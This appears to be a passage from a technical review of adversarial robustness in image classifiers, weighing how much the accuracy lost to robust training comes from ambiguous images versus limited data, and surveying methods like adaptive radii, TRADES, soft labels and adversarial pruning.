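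Such conflicts are rare in CIFAR-10, where none of the 10,000 test images lies within 2ε of a training image with a different label. If new images come from the same source, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of them lie that close to such an image.

### A classifier that is accurate and robust

Yang and colleagues' proof that such separation makes accuracy and robustness compatible relies on the classifier described earlier, which picks the class of the nearest possible image. To build it, they assume that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and give each class i the score

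f(x)ᵢ = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

The classifier predicts the class with the lowest score.

For example, let r be 0.1 and take a picture of a bird that is 0.25 from the nearest possible picture of a deer. Its scores are 0 for bird and 2.5 for deer, and the classifier predicts the class with the lowest score. After a perturbation of size 0.08, the bird score is at most 0.8 and the deer score is at least (0.25 − 0.08)/0.1 = 1.7, so the prediction is still "bird". Each score changes by at most 1/r = 10 per unit of distance, so this classifier also satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 10.

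The construction needs the distance to every possible image of a class, which nobody can compute. Park and colleagues tested the obvious substitute, the distance to the nearest training image. Choosing the label of the nearest training image under ℓ∞ gave the wrong class for 21% of MNIST test images, 82% of CIFAR-10 test images and 95% of CIFAR-100 test images. (They label these figures "accuracy" in their table but describe high error rates in their text, and 95% accuracy on CIFAR-100 would be implausibly high for such a simple method.) Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the nearest training image gives very little information about the class there.

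In CIFAR-10, the image nearest to a given photograph usually has the wrong label, so images of the same class are not much closer together than images of different classes. Two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel value, which is enough to put them far apart under ℓ∞. The separation of 0.212 between classes therefore mostly reflects how thinly 50,000 photographs cover the space of possible images.

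Park and colleagues go further and conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the images. They show that nearest-neighbour classification is perfect if every class is narrower than the gaps between classes, and that real datasets don't meet this condition. But a classifier can be accurate and robust even when the condition isn't met. Suppose class A occupies the line from 0 to 0.4 and class B from 0.6 to 1. Each class is twice as wide as the gap, yet a classifier that switches at 0.5 makes no mistakes and is robust at any radius below 0.1.

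### Images missing from the datasets

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images, but they measured only the images in the datasets. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. This absence is good evidence about the accuracy a network can reach on those test sets, but weak evidence about what the ε-balls contain, since most points in a ball are images that no camera has recorded.

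Human labels show that balls can cross the true boundary between classes even when a dataset passes the separation test. On MNIST, the balls around differently labelled training images do not overlap at ε = 0.3, but Tramèr and colleagues could change many digits into other digits within that radius. They also cite earlier research in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Balls of that radius do not overlap either, because half the smallest distance between classes is 27/255.

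Balaji and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports. For a radius of 8/255, they illustrate the problem with the bird whose ball contains deer, but they do not count such cases or ask people to label the pictures. They also show training images that their method identified as close to the border. Many of these look ambiguous, and they visibly turn into another class at 16/255, twice the usual radius.

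One reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that well-separated classes do not exist outside curated datasets. Real pictures have uneven lighting, and other objects often hide part of the subject. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors replied, but wrote that the reply had settled only some of these concerns. Yang and colleagues also warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

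Tramèr and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sides. MNIST consists of centred, straightened digits in nearly pure black and white, so even an infinite supply of such digits might never include the altered ones. Curating the digits this way also creates shortcuts for a network. The number of bright pixels should be a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and perturbations of 0.4 do not destroy it. A network can use such clues to score well on the test set while ignoring changes that people consider decisive.

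The reviewer's objection has some support even on MNIST, the simplest dataset. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attack that slightly rotated and shifted each digit, then added an ℓ∞ perturbation. This extra variety made it harder to keep the networks robust as ε grew.

### Digits that people relabelled

Estimating how often a ball crosses the true boundary requires searching it for images that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes an MNIST digit and finds the most similar training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moves the digit towards that image as far as ε permits. They made 100 altered digits for each radius with the program, and one of the authors altered another 50 by hand with an image editor.

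Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which had been altered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The program's figures probably underestimate how many balls contain another digit. At a radius of 0.4, a person with an editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program, so in many of the program's failures, the ball did contain another digit and the program didn't find it. The 70% rule also excludes digits that became unreadable or that people disagreed about, even though the original label is doubtful for those too.

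With 100 digits, the study's result of 21% is consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 30%. The 40 people gave about 2,000 labels to more than 300 altered digits, or fewer than seven per digit on average. The radii are also large. The share would surely be smaller at 0.1, the radius in Yang and colleagues' comparison, but Tramèr and colleagues did not measure it.

Training with CR made networks worse on the relabelled digits. At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network assigned the new human label to 33% of them, while a network trained with PGD at that radius assigned it to none. Clean accuracy does not reflect this loss because the standard test set contains no such digits.

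### Photographs that stopped showing their class

The main evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, whose best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid.

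For 39% of the invalid images (about 280, or 2.8% of the test set), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. These images had become convincing pictures of something else. The other invalid images no longer showed any class clearly.

The 727 invalid images account for 7.3 of the network's 26.3 percentage points of robust error, so ambiguity explains a little over a quarter of it. The other 19 points are failures on images that still showed their class. Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

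Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that a person would label about 90% of all the attacked images correctly. The estimate assumes that the three people, who were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images they labeled, would have been right on all of the other 7,371. Nobody checked those images, so the study would have missed any that changed class for people without fooling the network.

The attack also targeted the network, and one that targeted people would probably do more damage. But perturbations do not explain every invalid image. The raters were right about 25% less often on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the originals. There were also only three raters, and they had a stake in the result because they came from the team that proposed the idea of invalid images.

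A separate calculation in the same paper gives a similar ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to the results of many training runs and extrapolated them to unlimited computing power and perfect generated images. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest run used. The agreement between the two ceilings is some evidence for them, but such a long extrapolation could easily be off by several points.

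### Disagreement over unaltered images

People can also disagree about the label of an unperturbed image, though this is very rare on MNIST. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, all labelers agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. Each unaltered digit had about 20 labels, so probably only one person disagreed in each of those two cases.

The hard-to-read 7 in the earlier examples is therefore not typical of MNIST, although such digits may be common in handwriting that nobody has cleaned up. CIFAR-10 photographs are harder to read because they are so small. Raters in Bartoldson and colleagues' study made mistakes on original images, which shows that some are difficult to read. But those images were selected from ones on which a strong network had failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often people disagree across the whole dataset.

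### The first measurements of the cost

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) drew wide attention to the loss of clean accuracy. In it, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with PGD at several ℓ∞ radii.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
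| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 97.37% at a radius of 0.3, and did not fall at 0.1. Mixing clean images into the CIFAR-10 training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of accuracy is inevitable, and proved it for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many other features each average +η for one class and −η for the other, but are so noisy that any one of them is nearly useless. Averaged together, they predict the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can move every feature by 2η can shift their averages to those of the other class. Under this attack, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

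They attribute the loss in accuracy to weak features that people ignore, not to unclear images. In their example, however, the attack shifts each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages. An attacked example then looks like a typical member of the other class on every feature but one, much like an ambiguous image. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this task overlap, whereas the distance between classes in image datasets is much larger than the perturbations.

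### VanillaBench and the present cost

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not what ordinary training would have achieved. For each of the 186 robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) subtracts an ordinary network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. One comparison uses the best ordinary result on Papers with Code, a site that lists published results. Another uses an ordinary network of the same architecture, which was available for 90 of the 186.

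| Dataset and radius | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to the same architecture (networks compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 (30) |

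The last column is the better measure of the accuracy lost to robust training, since the best ordinary networks also have better designs. It is still imperfect because the ordinary figures come from separate projects with their own training methods. The gap also looks smaller for ImageNet because Bunzel chose figures from an older training recipe, and for CIFAR because about a quarter of the robust networks had extra training data.

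The averages cover networks published since 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy current methods lose. Between 2019 and 2024, the average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6% to 77.4% on ImageNet and from 87.0% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and two other papers give better figures for CIFAR.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on a mixture of real and generated images. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the final layer of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's internal features with typical features for each class. The table compares their results with those of the most robust networks in VanillaBench, which use a method called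 MeanSparse.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang | 91.9% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% | 96.1% |
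| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Wang's 76.4% is not directly comparable with the other figures. The new layer makes the gradients unreliable, so Wang designed a special attack to measure robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues' original network scores 74.1% under that attack, slightly more than its 73.7% under AutoAttack. Adding the new layer lowered that network's clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

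On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between the best robust network and the best ordinary one is now less than four points. In VanillaBench, the smallest gap is 10.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.5 on ImageNet. In both cases, the network with the smallest gap is less robust than the MeanSparse network.

### How much of the loss ambiguity explains

On CIFAR-10, a classifier could satisfy CR at every training image and still label every test image correctly. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label is 0.220, seven times the usual radius, so no test image lies in a ball that requires the wrong label. Ambiguity can lower the measured accuracy only indirectly, if a network learns the wrong label for part of a ball and applies it more widely.

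The loss of accuracy does not rise with the frequency of ambiguity. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, perturbations can turn at least a fifth of the digits into another digit, but Tsipras and colleagues measured a loss of only two percentage points there, compared with 2.6 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A change of two brightness levels should almost never alter what a photograph shows, so most of the CIFAR-10 loss must have another cause.

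Some of the accuracy loss comes from too little training data. Wu and colleagues trained one network design on different mixtures of real and generated images at a radius of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 77.2% with only the real CIFAR-10 training set and 94.4% when generated images made up 90% of the mixture. Accuracy under PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. The radius and the test images were the same throughout, so ambiguity in the test set cannot explain the 17-point gain in clean accuracy.

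Robustness does not account for all of those 17 points, because vision transformers need a lot of data for ordinary training too, and Wu and colleagues do not report an ordinary network for comparison. The generated pictures may also have been clearer than the real ones. Even so, the experiment is the strongest evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. Their best network misclassifies 4.2% of clean test images, so ambiguity can account for at most 4.2 points of lost accuracy. That limit applies to a network with a robust accuracy of 75%, and enforcing CR at the other 25% of images might reduce clean accuracy further.

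Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD. It classified 99.8% of the training images correctly and withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of them, but on test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network came close to satisfying all the training constraints at once but generalised poorly to new images, so contradictions between training images cannot be the main problem.

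Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, raised the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 83.5% to 85.2%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. One NeurIPS reviewer remarked that dropout is not a solution, and another wanted a comparison with stopping training early. Ambiguity may also contribute to poor generalisation. Dong and colleagues argue that attacked training images carry unreliable labels and that networks overfit to those labels.

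A boundary that has to stay a certain distance from every training image may need more bends than one that only has to separate the images, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Yang and colleagues compared two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 97.5% with the strongest setting of TRADES and 99.2% after ordinary training. The larger network lost no accuracy, reaching 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% without it.

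Making a network larger helps less once it is already large. Wu and colleagues gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by moving to a larger transformer, and 0.6 points by training the smaller one three times as long. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the record for robust accuracy with a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, by using the same computing power to train on more images.

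For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ambiguity probably explains at most a few points of lost clean accuracy, and lack of data explains much more. CIFAR-100 is harder to judge. Its classes are closer together, which should make ambiguous images more common, but it also has a tenth as many training images per class. Wu and colleagues' network has over seven points more clean accuracy than the MeanSparse network at almost the same robust accuracy, so at least that much of the MeanSparse network's loss was avoidable.

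None of these studies isolates the effect of ambiguity. Balaji and colleagues recovered some clean accuracy by using smaller radii near the border, but smaller radii make training easier whether or not the images are ambiguous. A cleaner test would train two networks, one with the constraint relaxed on images that people find ambiguous and the other with it relaxed by the same amount on an equal number of randomly chosen images, and compare their clean accuracy.

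## Training when some images are ambiguous

An engineer has to tell clear images from ambiguous ones before relaxing classification robustness (CR) only for the ambiguous ones. Nobody knows exactly where the true boundary between two classes lies, so every test for ambiguity is indirect. A test can measure the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, the distance to the nearest image of another class, or how often people disagree about the label.

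### Finding the ambiguous images

Wang and colleagues attack each correctly classified CIFAR-10 training image at 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius. If the attack succeeds, they treat the image as a boundary image. The test needs no human labels, but it finds images close to the network's decision boundary, which may be far from the true one. A change of less than one brightness level cannot turn a clear picture of a bird into a picture of a deer. If such a change alters the prediction, either the picture was already unclear or the network handles a clear picture badly, and the test doesn't show which.

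Some training methods use rougher measures of distance to the decision boundary. GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), counts the PGD steps needed to change the prediction. MAIL, from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), uses a margin between the class probabilities. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn that step counts can be an inaccurate measure of robustness and that a larger lead in the scores need not mean a larger distance. The dual-norm rule estimates the ℓ∞ distance by dividing the correct class's lead by the ℓ1 length of that lead's gradient. If the lead is 1 at two images but the gradient's length is 10 at one and 50 at the other, the distances are about 0.1 and 0.02.

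The decision boundary also moves during training. Xu and colleagues ran one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images and calculated whether the boundary was moving towards or away from each image. It was moving towards about 29% of the images within 8/255 of it, even though the step trained on those images. An image can therefore pass the test in one epoch and fail it in the next. Repeating the test over several epochs and with different network designs gives a steadier result, although networks trained on the same data can share weaknesses.

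One way to find ambiguous images is to search for each image's nearest neighbour with a different label, which does not depend on a network. Under the usual norms, any such pair within 2ε of each other definitely conflicts. Yang and colleagues used this search to find the SVHN photograph stored twice with different labels. But the search misses most ambiguous images, because the picture that an ambiguous image could turn into is usually not in the dataset.

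The search can also flag images that people find clear. Two night photographs whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 0.05 are at most 0.05 apart in ℓ∞ distance, whatever they show. This is less than 2ε, which is about 0.063 for ε = 8/255, so CR cannot hold at both if their labels differ. The labels may still be right, and brightening the photographs may remove the conflict.

Human labels are the most direct evidence of what an image shows, but a few labels per image are not enough to tell reliably whether it is ambiguous. If 30% of people would read a digit as a 9 and the rest as a 7, five annotators will be unanimous about 17% of the time. People can also disagree about a clear image because they are careless or the instructions are vague.

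Agreement about the original image is weak evidence that the rest of its ball has the same class. People almost always agreed on Tramèr and colleagues' unaltered digits, even though many such digits changed class within the ball. Annotators should therefore also see perturbed copies, including some that the engineer has moved towards another class. This takes a lot of labour, so it makes sense to pick candidates with the automatic tests and have people check only those.

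### A separate radius for each image

Instance adaptive adversarial training, the method of Balaji and colleagues, gives each training image its own radius. Training starts with a warm-up at a single radius, usually for ten epochs on CIFAR. After that, the program updates each image's stored radius once per epoch:

1. It runs PGD at the stored radius plus a small step γ. If the prediction stays correct, it selects this larger radius.
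2. If the attack succeeds, it runs PGD at the stored radius. If the prediction stays correct, it selects the stored radius.
3. If that attack also succeeds, it selects the stored radius minus γ.
4. It moves the stored radius part of the way to the selected one: new radius = (1 − β) · stored radius + β · selected radius.
5. It attacks the image at the new radius and trains on the result. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, it trains on that image instead.

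For example, suppose the stored radius is 8/255, γ is 2/255 and β is 0.5. The new radius is 9/255 if the image survives the first attack, 8/255 if it survives only the second, and 7/255 if it survives neither. The program may run three attacks per image in each epoch, whereas ordinary adversarial training runs one.

Without the warm-up, all the radii would shrink quickly because an untrained network fails nearly every attack. For ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, leaving out the warm-up on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 2.4 points but lowered robust accuracy by 3.1 points.

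The table compares the method, with warm-up, to training at a single radius. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps at 8/255. WideResNet is a larger network.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | single radius | 83.20% | 42.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | adaptive | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | single radius | 86.85% | 44.84% |
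| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | adaptive | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | single radius | 55.11% | 19.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | adaptive | 63.90% | 17.11% |

A smaller radius for every image would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR networks at each fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these. The WideResNet result is less clear, because when the attack came from a separately trained copy of the network, the adaptive WideResNet was 4.6 points less accurate than the one trained at a single radius.

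On ImageNet, the adaptive method did better than the comparison network, a ResNet-50 trained at 16/255, at small radii and worse at large ones. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which made them easier to resist than attacks that may choose any class.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single radius | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
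| Adaptive | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The method's main weakness is that it is circular, because the network's own failures determine how hard its training will be. If the network is weak on a perfectly clear stop sign, the attack succeeds and the radius shrinks, so later training does less to correct the weakness. The radius can also grow when it should not. Some of the MNIST networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept predicting the original digit on images that had been altered until people saw a different one. The attack fails on such a network, so the update rule would increase the radius even though the correct label has changed.

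Balaji and colleagues show that many of the images with small radii look ambiguous, which suggests that the rule often works as intended. An engineer can limit the errors by setting a minimum radius of 1/255 or 2/255, since changes that small should not alter what a clear image shows. The engineer can also use human labels of perturbed images to set a maximum radius.

### Weaker perturbations near the decision boundary

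Wang and colleagues use a simpler method, training on boundary images with perturbations of at most ε/10 and keeping the full radius for the other correctly classified images. In a preliminary experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they reduced the perturbations on boundary images either to ε/10 or to zero. Neither change had much effect on robustness, and well-chosen small perturbations improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images in the same way greatly lowered robustness.

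The comparison does not prove that boundary images are unimportant for robustness. If only a small share of images fail at 0.8/255, changing how the network trains on them cannot have much effect, whereas the other group contains most of the data. Even so, an engineer can relax the constraint on these images without losing much robustness.

Their full method, RAAT, adds a second loss term. The program makes two versions of an image, for example by cropping and flipping it, then attacks both and blends the results. The second term trains the network so that its output for the blended image matches its outputs for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. Cons-AT has a similar term but treats boundary images like any others. The table gives averages of three runs with ResNet-18 at 8/255.

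| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cons-AT | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | RAAT | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT improves on PGD in every column, but its lead over Cons-AT is about as large as the variation between runs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra loss term, although Wang and colleagues report that each part helps on its own. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%.

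### The case for giving boundary images more weight

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* recommends the opposite treatment, giving images near the decision boundary more weight in the loss because they do more to determine where the boundary lies. It argues that networks have limited capacity, since even large ones hardly reached zero error on attacked CIFAR-10 training images within 100 epochs. Images far from the boundary are already safe, and their number grows during training, so they may use up capacity that the network needs elsewhere.

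GAIRAT gives each image this weight:

weight = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

Here K is the total number of PGD steps, κ is the number of steps before the prediction changes, and increasing λ makes the weights more equal. With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image has a weight of about 0.98 if κ = 3 and about 0.0025 if κ = 8, roughly 400 times less. The program then rescales the weights within each batch.

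GAIRAT's reported gain in robustness disappeared under a stronger attack. GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.76% under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) found that the weighting made the gradients less useful to PGD. An attack that corrected for this reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.89%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

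Wang and colleagues collected AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from several papers. They describe two earlier methods, MMA and HAT, as reducing the pressure on boundary images.

| Method | Boundary images receive | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | the usual treatment | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| GAIRAT | more weight | 58.43% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | more weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
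| MMA | a radius suited to each image | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | less pressure, through added helper images | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| RAAT | weaker perturbations | 58.53% | 25.65% |

The papers used different training settings, so small differences between their results mean little. The results in the table do not clearly support either side, because MMA lost almost as much robustness as GAIRAT.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, offer another explanation. They compared a PGD-trained network's scores on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The scores changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training made the scores stable enough on the images where the attack succeeded, but left the decision boundary in the wrong place. Another possible reason for the smaller changes is that the network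 gives unclear images smaller scores overall, which would also shrink the top score's lead over the others.

Both sides of the dispute select images close to the network's decision boundary, but these include both clear and ambiguous images. A clear stop sign that the network handles badly should get more training, while a digit halfway between a 7 and a 9 should get less. GAIRAT also gives large weights to misclassified images, so a mislabelled image can have a lot of influence. Extra weight is therefore reasonable only after someone has checked the labels.

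### Soft labels

A soft label gives each class a probability instead of naming one class as certain. If 70% of annotators read a digit as a 7 and 30% as a 9, its soft label is 0.7 for 7 and 0.3 for 9. The cross-entropy loss then becomes

−0.7 · log(probability of 7) − 0.3 · log(probability of 9)

This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label. If the network gives 7 a probability of 0.9, training on a hard label of 7 would raise that probability, but training on the soft label lowers it towards 0.7.

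Soft labels also reduce the conflict between overlapping balls. Suppose two images have different labels and their balls share a point. With hard labels, the conflict raises the lowest possible average loss at that point from zero to 0.693. If the labels are instead 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest possible average loss is still 0.693, but it would be 0.673 for either label alone, so the conflict adds only 0.02. CR still cannot hold at both images, since their most likely classes differ, but training pushes the model much less strongly towards that impossible result.

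Few datasets record enough votes per image for this, so some methods take soft labels from the network's own predictions. TE keeps a running average of the predictions for each attacked image and penalises departures from it. ADR generates soft labels meant to reflect how an attack changes the image. In Wang and colleagues' collection of CIFAR-100 results, TE reached 56.45% clean accuracy and 26.30% under AutoAttack, and ADR reached 56.54% and 26.42%. Both methods had robust accuracy about 1.3 points higher than PGD training, with almost the same clean accuracy.

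Labels from the network are circular in the same way as adaptive radii, because a confident mistake produces a confident wrong label. Votes from people avoid this problem, but people vote on the original image, so their labels may be wrong for a perturbed copy. Soft labels also make robustness harder to achieve. If a network matches a label of 0.55 to 0.45, the two class probabilities differ by only 0.1, and a small perturbation can easily reverse their order.

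### Comparing with the network's own output

TRADES does not need a list of ambiguous images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive it by splitting a network's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unperturbed images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lies within ε of its decision boundary. When Balaji and colleagues switched their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to adaptive radii, the natural error fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, but the boundary error under their attack rose from 40.8% to 46.1%.

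The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

loss = L(N(x̂), y) + β · max over x in the ball of D(N(x̂), N(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures the difference between the network's probabilities for the clean and perturbed images, and β (1/λ in the paper) sets the weight of this difference. The attack searches for the perturbed image that makes this difference largest. It starts from a slightly perturbed image because the difference is smallest at x̂, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

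For an ambiguous image, this comparison penalizes the network less than a comparison with the label does. Suppose the network gives a digit probabilities of 0.55 for 7 and 0.45 for 9, and an attack changes both to 0.5. If the label is 7, ordinary adversarial training has a loss of 0.693 at the attacked point and pushes the network to become more certain. The usual choice of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is only about 0.005 here, so the second term has little effect. Like standard robustness (SR), the second term lets the network remain uncertain throughout the ball.

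The weight β controls how much clean accuracy the network loses. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. With β = 0.1, clean accuracy was 91.3% and robust accuracy was 26.5%. With β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and with β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%.

With β = 6, their larger network reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for an earlier PGD-trained network, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. The advantage is smaller in Wang and colleagues' newer comparison. With ResNet-18, TRADES scored 47.62% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.74% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

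A large β can still be harmful when ambiguity is widespread. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the correct label alternates along a line in strips of width ε. The perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, because every point is within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. As β grows, the loss increasingly favours this useless classifier.

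### Sets of labels and abstention

When an image has two reasonable labels, the network can return both. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) discusses EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures, each labelled with one of ten types of land use. A picture labelled "highway" may also show a river or fields, so the choice of a single label can be arbitrary.

A network is relaxed top-K robust at an image if, for some k up to K, the set of its k highest-scoring classes stays the same under every perturbation within ε. Suppose the network scores a digit 3.0 for 7, 2.8 for 9 and 0.5 for 1, with the other classes lower still, and no perturbation within ε can reduce one class's lead over another by more than 0.8. The 7 leads the 9 by only 0.2, so the top class may change. But the 9 leads the 1 by 2.3, so the top two classes will remain 7 and 9, and the network can safely return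 "7 or 9".

The program calculates a bound on how fast the difference between any two scores can change. The network answers if this bound guarantees a stable set of at most K classes, and abstains otherwise. The check takes little more time than an ordinary prediction, but the bound is loose, so the network abstains more often than necessary.

An engineer can also specify groups of classes that may appear together in an answer, which Leino and Fredrikson call affinity sets. One of their sets for EuroSAT contains "highway", "river" and one other class. The table shows their results at a radius of 0.141. "Certified" is the share of test images for which the correct label is in a guaranteed set.

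| Permitted answers on EuroSAT | Certified | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| One class, or a set with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| The same, and the two crop classes together | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| Any set of up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |

The network limited to one class abstained on 39% of the highway pictures, and the network that could return up to three classes gave a guaranteed answer for 72% of those. Many of the sets of classes it returned made sense, such as "highway" with "annual crop" for a road through a field.

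Part of the improvement comes from the easier test, because an answer that lists three of ten classes is more likely to include the right one. The relaxed objective may also help training. On CIFAR-100, a network that could return up to five classes gave a guaranteed single class for 5% of the images on which the stricter network had abstained.

Whether a set of classes is useful depends on how the system uses it. A cheque-reading program can send "7 or 9" to a clerk, but a car that reads a sign as "30 or 80" needs a safe rule for choosing between them. An attacker may be able to influence which class in a set ranks first, so a set should contain only classes that can be confused with little harm. Abstention has a similar limit, because a perturbation can still make the network give no answer.

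### Removing and relabelling images

When two training images conflict, an engineer can remove one. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) presents adversarial pruning, which removes as few images as possible so that no two images with different labels remain within 2ε of each other. The method builds a graph with a point for each image and a line between every conflicting pair, then looks for the fewest points whose removal deletes all the lines. With two classes, standard algorithms find the smallest set quickly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm removes at most twice as many images as necessary.

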